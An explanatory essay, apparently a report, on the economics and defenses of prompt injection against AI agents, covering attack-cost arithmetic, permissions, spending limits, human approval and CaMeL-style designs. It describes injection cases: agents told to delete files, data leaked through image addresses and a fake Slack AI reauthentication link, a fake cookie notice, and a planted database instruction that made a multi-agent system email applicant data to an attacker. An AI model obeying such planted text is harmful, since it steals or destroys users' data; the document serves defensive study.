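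Willison also describes hackers who took over prominent Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. He says this hardly qualifies as prompt injection, because the hackers simply made a request that the chatbot had the power to grant.

Google looked for attacks already on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model sorted them by apparent intent and people checked the results.

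Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, or instructions to promote a business. Promotion is the closest to ordinary spam, because each success is probably worth little and the attacker hopes for many. The researchers found only a few injections meant to steal data, all unsophisticated. Others told the agent to delete all files on the user's computer. Google considered these unlikely to work and thought most came from people experimenting or playing pranks. Nobody would earn money from the deletions, so making the attack slightly harder might not discourage the people who write them.

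The number of malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects further growth because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many pages it is based on. The search would also have missed injections with unusual wording and those in emails or most social media, including posts on X like the one that started the Grok theft. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attacks in the same week.

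So far, the record fits Florêncio and Herley's view that many possible attacks aren't profitable. In May 2026 Willison wrote that the large agent security disaster he expected had still not happened. But Google explains the small number of serious attacks differently. It says that, until recently, hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. If that was the main obstacle, serious attacks may become more common as agents improve.

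### Is 99 percent a failing grade?

Developers of AI agents now describe their defenses as raising the cost of attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it hopes to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise says that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts responded to OpenAI's statement by calling the risk "a feature not a bug".

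Willison had objected to this approach two months earlier, when Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described the protections in Atlas. Stuckey acknowledged that attackers would "spend significant time and resources" getting around them. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, replied that this was why he did not trust such protections. "In application security 99% is a failing grade," he wrote, because a motivated attacker will find the attacks that still work. Elsewhere, he calls a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks "effectively worthless".

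SQL injection has a complete fix, and Willison cites it to reject the common reply that no security measure is perfect. If programmers apply the fix incorrectly in one place, they can correct the mistake and be fully protected again. He argues that if the fix worked only 99 percent of the time, no system built on a relational database would be safe.

The calculations above support Willison when one success is worth a lot and the attacker can keep trying. A defense that stops 99 percent of attempts still leaves the attacker in the earlier example with up to $99,900 to spend on development. But "worthless" is too strong as a general rule. A defense that stops 85 percent of attempts deters the spammer who wants one-cent accounts, and one that doesn't deter anybody can still reduce losses. The SQL comparison is a good reason to prefer a complete fix where one exists, but it doesn't settle whether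 to use a partial defense when there isn't one.

OpenAI's position has a different weakness, because OpenAI doesn't say which cost it is raising or by how much. Finding attacks before criminals do should increase F, because attackers have to search longer for one that OpenAI has missed. Training the model on those attacks lowers p. Neither has much effect on c, the cost that CAPTCHAs raised.

OpenAI's plan to detect and block attacks quickly may deter attackers the most, because it reduces N, the number of attempts. Suppose an injection cost $5,000 to develop and OpenAI blocked it after 50 attempts. With a 1 percent success rate and a $10,000 payoff, the attacker would earn an average of $4,995 after paying for the attempts, which is $5 less than the injection cost to develop. If the same injection lasted for 1,000 attempts, he would make an average profit of almost $95,000.

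Willison likes OpenAI's plan to watch for new attacks across all its users, because a successful one "should have a small window of opportunity". But he points out that this doesn't help the people it reaches first. In the example, the chance that at least one of the 50 attempts succeeds is 39 percent. An email provider can tolerate a few spam accounts before it detects them, but the first victim of a prompt injection may lose $10,000 before OpenAI detects the attack.

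Outsiders can't judge from OpenAI's post whether it has raised the cost enough, because the post omits what attackers spend on a working injection, how many users the injection reaches before OpenAI blocks it, and what the attackers gain. Motoyama and colleagues could buy CAPTCHA answers and compare the price with the value of an account, which made their economic argument much easier to check.

The two sides have since moved closer on how people should use agents. After Irarrázaval's challenge in June 2026, Willison wrote that the training of the best models seemed to make attacks "much harder to pull off". He still advised against using those models in any system where an injection could do irreversible damage. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access. Both recommendations limit what an attacker can gain or destroy if an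 injection succeeds.

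## What would have to limit the damage behind an imperfect prompt injection defense?

An email provider can tolerate a CAPTCHA that lets some spammers through, partly because it can close a spam account before the spammer has earned much from it. An AI agent with an imperfect prompt injection defense needs a similar safeguard that limits what an attacker gains when an injection works.

To make attacks unprofitable on average, the payoff per success has to stay below the marginal cost divided by the success rate:

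c / p

If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 1 percent of the time, the limit is $10. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, it is $50.

These limits assume that the attacker pays ten cents for every agent he reaches. But a web page costs its author the same whether one agent reads it or a million do. If the page costs $1 to put online and 100 agents read it, each attempt costs one cent, and the limit at a 1 percent success rate is $1. If 10,000 agents read it, the limit is one cent.

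An attacker has to find a working injection only once. That work raises the payoff needed to make an attack worthwhile, but only slightly if the injection reaches a large enough audience. Almost any payoff is then enough, so the defense reduces the number of victims without deterring the attacker. Whether the remaining losses are tolerable depends on how much harm each successful attack does and whether anyone can undo it.

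### Four deployments

The table compares four kinds of agent. The payoffs are rough guesses at the most an attacker could plausibly earn from one successful injection, and the $50 spending limit is an example. The last column gives a judgment of whether the argument for CAPTCHAs also applies to that agent, which it does if attacks are unprofitable or do little lasting harm.

| Deployment | Largest plausible payoff | Can anyone undo the harm? | Does the CAPTCHA argument hold? |
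|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer of public web pages, with no tools | Usually a few cents, for a biased recommendation | Mostly, because the reader can check the original page | Yes. Cheap attempts may continue, but each success does little harm |
| Shopping agent that can spend $50 a month | $50 | Often, through a refund | Partly. At ten cents per attempt, attacks pay at a 1 percent success rate and only break even at 0.2 percent, but each user's loss is small |
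| Email assistant that reads private mail and sends messages | Thousands of dollars, for a confidential contract or a password-reset link | No, because nobody can make the attacker forget what he has read | No. The payoff is far above the limit, and the harm is permanent |
| Coding agent with production credentials, which control a company's live systems | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Only partly. The company can replace credentials and restore backups, but can't recover stolen data | No. One success can also spread to the company's customers |

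An injected prompt could make a summarizer direct a reader to a fraudster's phone number, which might earn the fraudster much more than a few cents. But the page's author could have printed the number on the page anyway, so the injection adds only the reader's trust in the summary.

The same language model could run all four agents, so the differences in the table come from what each agent can access. A developer can make an imperfect defense easier to justify by removing some of the agent's abilities.

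### Permissions and spending limits

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email can't search the recipient's inbox, so an assistant reading the email shouldn't be able to either. An injection in the email then gains the stranger almost nothing. The rule also prevents some useful work, such as answering a stranger's question from the user's files.

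Permissions often become too broad because somebody sets them once and never reviews them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a purchasing agent. For convenience, a company lets the agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

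Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, argue that permissions should last only as long as the task that needs them. In their system, a language model proposes short-lived permissions, and ordinary software checks them before the agent does anything with lasting effects. An agent that books a flight would lose access to the calendar and payment card once it had finished. But a model that reads hostile text could propose permissions the task doesn't need, so the design's safety depends on the software that checks them.

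*AgentCap* (2026) adds a budget. Each permission specifies what the agent may do, with which files or accounts, for what purpose, for how long and up to what total. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent can't give it more authority than it has itself. The system reduced attack success with every model tested on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, InjecAgent, and no attack succeeded when GPT-5.4 ran the agent.

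A spending limit caps what an attacker can steal in one success, even if the attacker has full control of the model. The limit has to cover total spending over a period, since an agent limited to $50 per purchase could still make 100 purchases. An attacker can also take small sums from many people. If an injection reaches 10,000 shopping agents and works on 1 percent of them, a $50 limit on each agent still lets the attacker collect up to $5,000. A spending limit also doesn't protect a confidential document, because an agent can send it without spending money.

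### Asking a person first

An agent can ask the user before it sends money, deletes files or emails someone new. Asking for approval reduces p, because an attack then has to get past both the model and the user. It leaves V unchanged, unlike a spending limit.

If 1 percent of injections fool the model and the user rejects 90 percent of the resulting requests, the overall success rate is 0.1 percent. At ten cents per attempt, the average payoff an attacker needs from each success to break even rises from $10 to $100. This helps protect the shopping agent, but a thief who could empty a bank account would still profit.

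A 90 percent rejection rate may also be optimistic. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) warns that people who constantly have to approve actions may start saying yes to everything. He notes that this can happen to careful people too, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. If habit cuts the user's rejection rate to 20 percent, the approval step achieves very little, and the attacks' overall success rate rises to 0.8 percent.

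A user who pays attention can still approve a harmful action if the request is misleading. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) warns that an agent's confident presentation can persuade even experts to approve a bad plan. A request that shows the recipient's full address and the exact attachment at least gives the user something to check. A summary written by the agent is less reliable, because an injection may have influenced it.

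Approval therefore works best when the agent asks rarely and only about actions that matter, much as Google reserved its phone check for suspicious sign-ups. Narrow permissions reduce the number of requests, since an agent that can't send money never has to ask for approval to send it.

### Keeping private data away from the exit

An attacker can steal data through an injection only if the agent can read private data, reads text the attacker wrote, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, an assistant could read private mail and strangers' messages but have no way to send anything.

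Developers can easily overlook a way for data to leave the system. Willison (2024) describes a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, which could display images from any web address. An injection could make the assistant put private data into an image's address, and the user's software would send that data to the attacker when it loaded the image. GitHub fixed this by blocking images from untrusted sites. The same flaw had appeared in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q. Link previews can leak data in a similar way, because a chat program fetches the page as soon as the link appears.

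Even after a developer closes these routes, an attacker could still trick the user into leaking data. In a demonstration against Slack AI, a planted message made the assistant show a fake error with a link to "reauthenticate". The link's address contained a secret key, which the attacker would receive if the user clicked.

This kind of separation also doesn't prevent harms other than data theft. An agent with no outbound connection can still delete the user's files if it has permission.

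### Separating the plan from the data

The measures so far set an agent's limits before the user makes a request. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, sets separate limits for each request.

It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but can't use any tools. An email that tells the quarantined model to delete files therefore has no effect on the files.

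The design still let an injection change the data that the plan used. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is still correct, but the document goes to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

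1. The privileged model sees the request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the contents come from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
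4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a rule, such as "send only to trusted addresses". If it doesn't recognize the address, it can ask the user.

An attacker's email can't add a step to the program, however it is worded, because the privileged model finishes writing the program before the email is opened. This is the nearest equivalent to the fix for SQL injection, and it doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack. It also limits the damage a successful injection can do. A request to summarize the inbox produces a program with no step for sending mail, so an injection can at most distort the summary, provided that displaying the summary doesn't load images from the attacker's site.

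### What CaMeL costs

This design has trouble when the untrusted text itself specifies the task, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a user says "do what my landlord's email asks", the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

Estimates of the lost usefulness vary widely. According to the company TinyFish, CaMeL achieves provable security on 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested the released version of CaMeL through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system completed 59.

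The adapter may explain part of this difference, and the second result comes from researchers with a competing design. Tool documentation also matters, because the privileged model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one.

CaMeL also raises the defender's cost of running each task, whether or not anyone attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

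Somebody also has to write and update the rules that the interpreter checks. If the rules are too strict, the agent keeps asking for permission, and users start approving requests out of habit again.

CaMeL checks each rule only when the program reaches the relevant step, so a long task may fail near the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. This check can reject a plan to disconnect a company computer without approval and send the privileged model a description of what is missing. The interpreter still has to check facts that nobody knows in advance, such as the recipient's actual address. The early check can reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

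### Fixed plans and false information

An agent with a fixed plan can still be deceived about what it sees. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model has to prepare for many possible screens, so it writes a program with branches such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The agent then follows its plan and clicks on the advertisement, which opens the attacker's website.

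Rules are less useful here than for email, because the interpreter can check a message's recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen could close a window, delete a file or log the user in. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but they found ways to attack both checks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, their system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

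*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related choice in FIDES, another system that separates planning from untrusted text. FIDES can exempt yes-or-no answers from its rules because they give an attacker little influence. But the fake cookie notice shows that one false "yes" can be enough to do harm if a risky action in the plan depends on it.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The researchers asked the system to send a colleague named Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

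The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the data to Julie and to the attacker.

The researchers' follow-up system, multi-CaMeL, splits every request that one agent sends to another into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model can read the instructions but not the data. The interpreter refuses to run a request if its instructions contain anything derived from a tool's output.

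They compared the versions on a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1 percent against GPT-4.1 to zero against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. The more important evidence for multi-CaMeL is therefore its design, which closes the route used by every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent.

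On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Better models may therefore lose less performance to this kind of protection, even if they never become immune to injections.

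Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers on the trade-off in their designs, which constrain agents to stop them from solving arbitrary tasks. Schneier on Security similarly suggests that a restaurant's ordering system should handle food orders and refer everything else to a manager.

### Official advice

In December 2025 David C advised organizations to treat prompt injection as a risk they can reduce but not eliminate. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. He wants developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, and he cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on this approach. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

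He also recommends monitoring. An attacker usually has to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after developers had spent years building websites on databases without protecting them. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without designing for prompt injection.

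The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance on May 1, 2026. They tell organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They call for human approval at important steps, ways to reverse an agent's actions, and barriers that stop a failure from spreading. They say agents should start with little autonomy and gain more only as their operators learn how they behave. An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person.

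Under that advice, an organization could use the summarizer and perhaps the shopping agent, but not the email assistant or the coding agent as described in the table. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still encouraged organizations to explore AI to improve their cyber security, but it listed prompt injection among the dangers of giving agents autonomy, tools and privileges together. The joint guidance also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.
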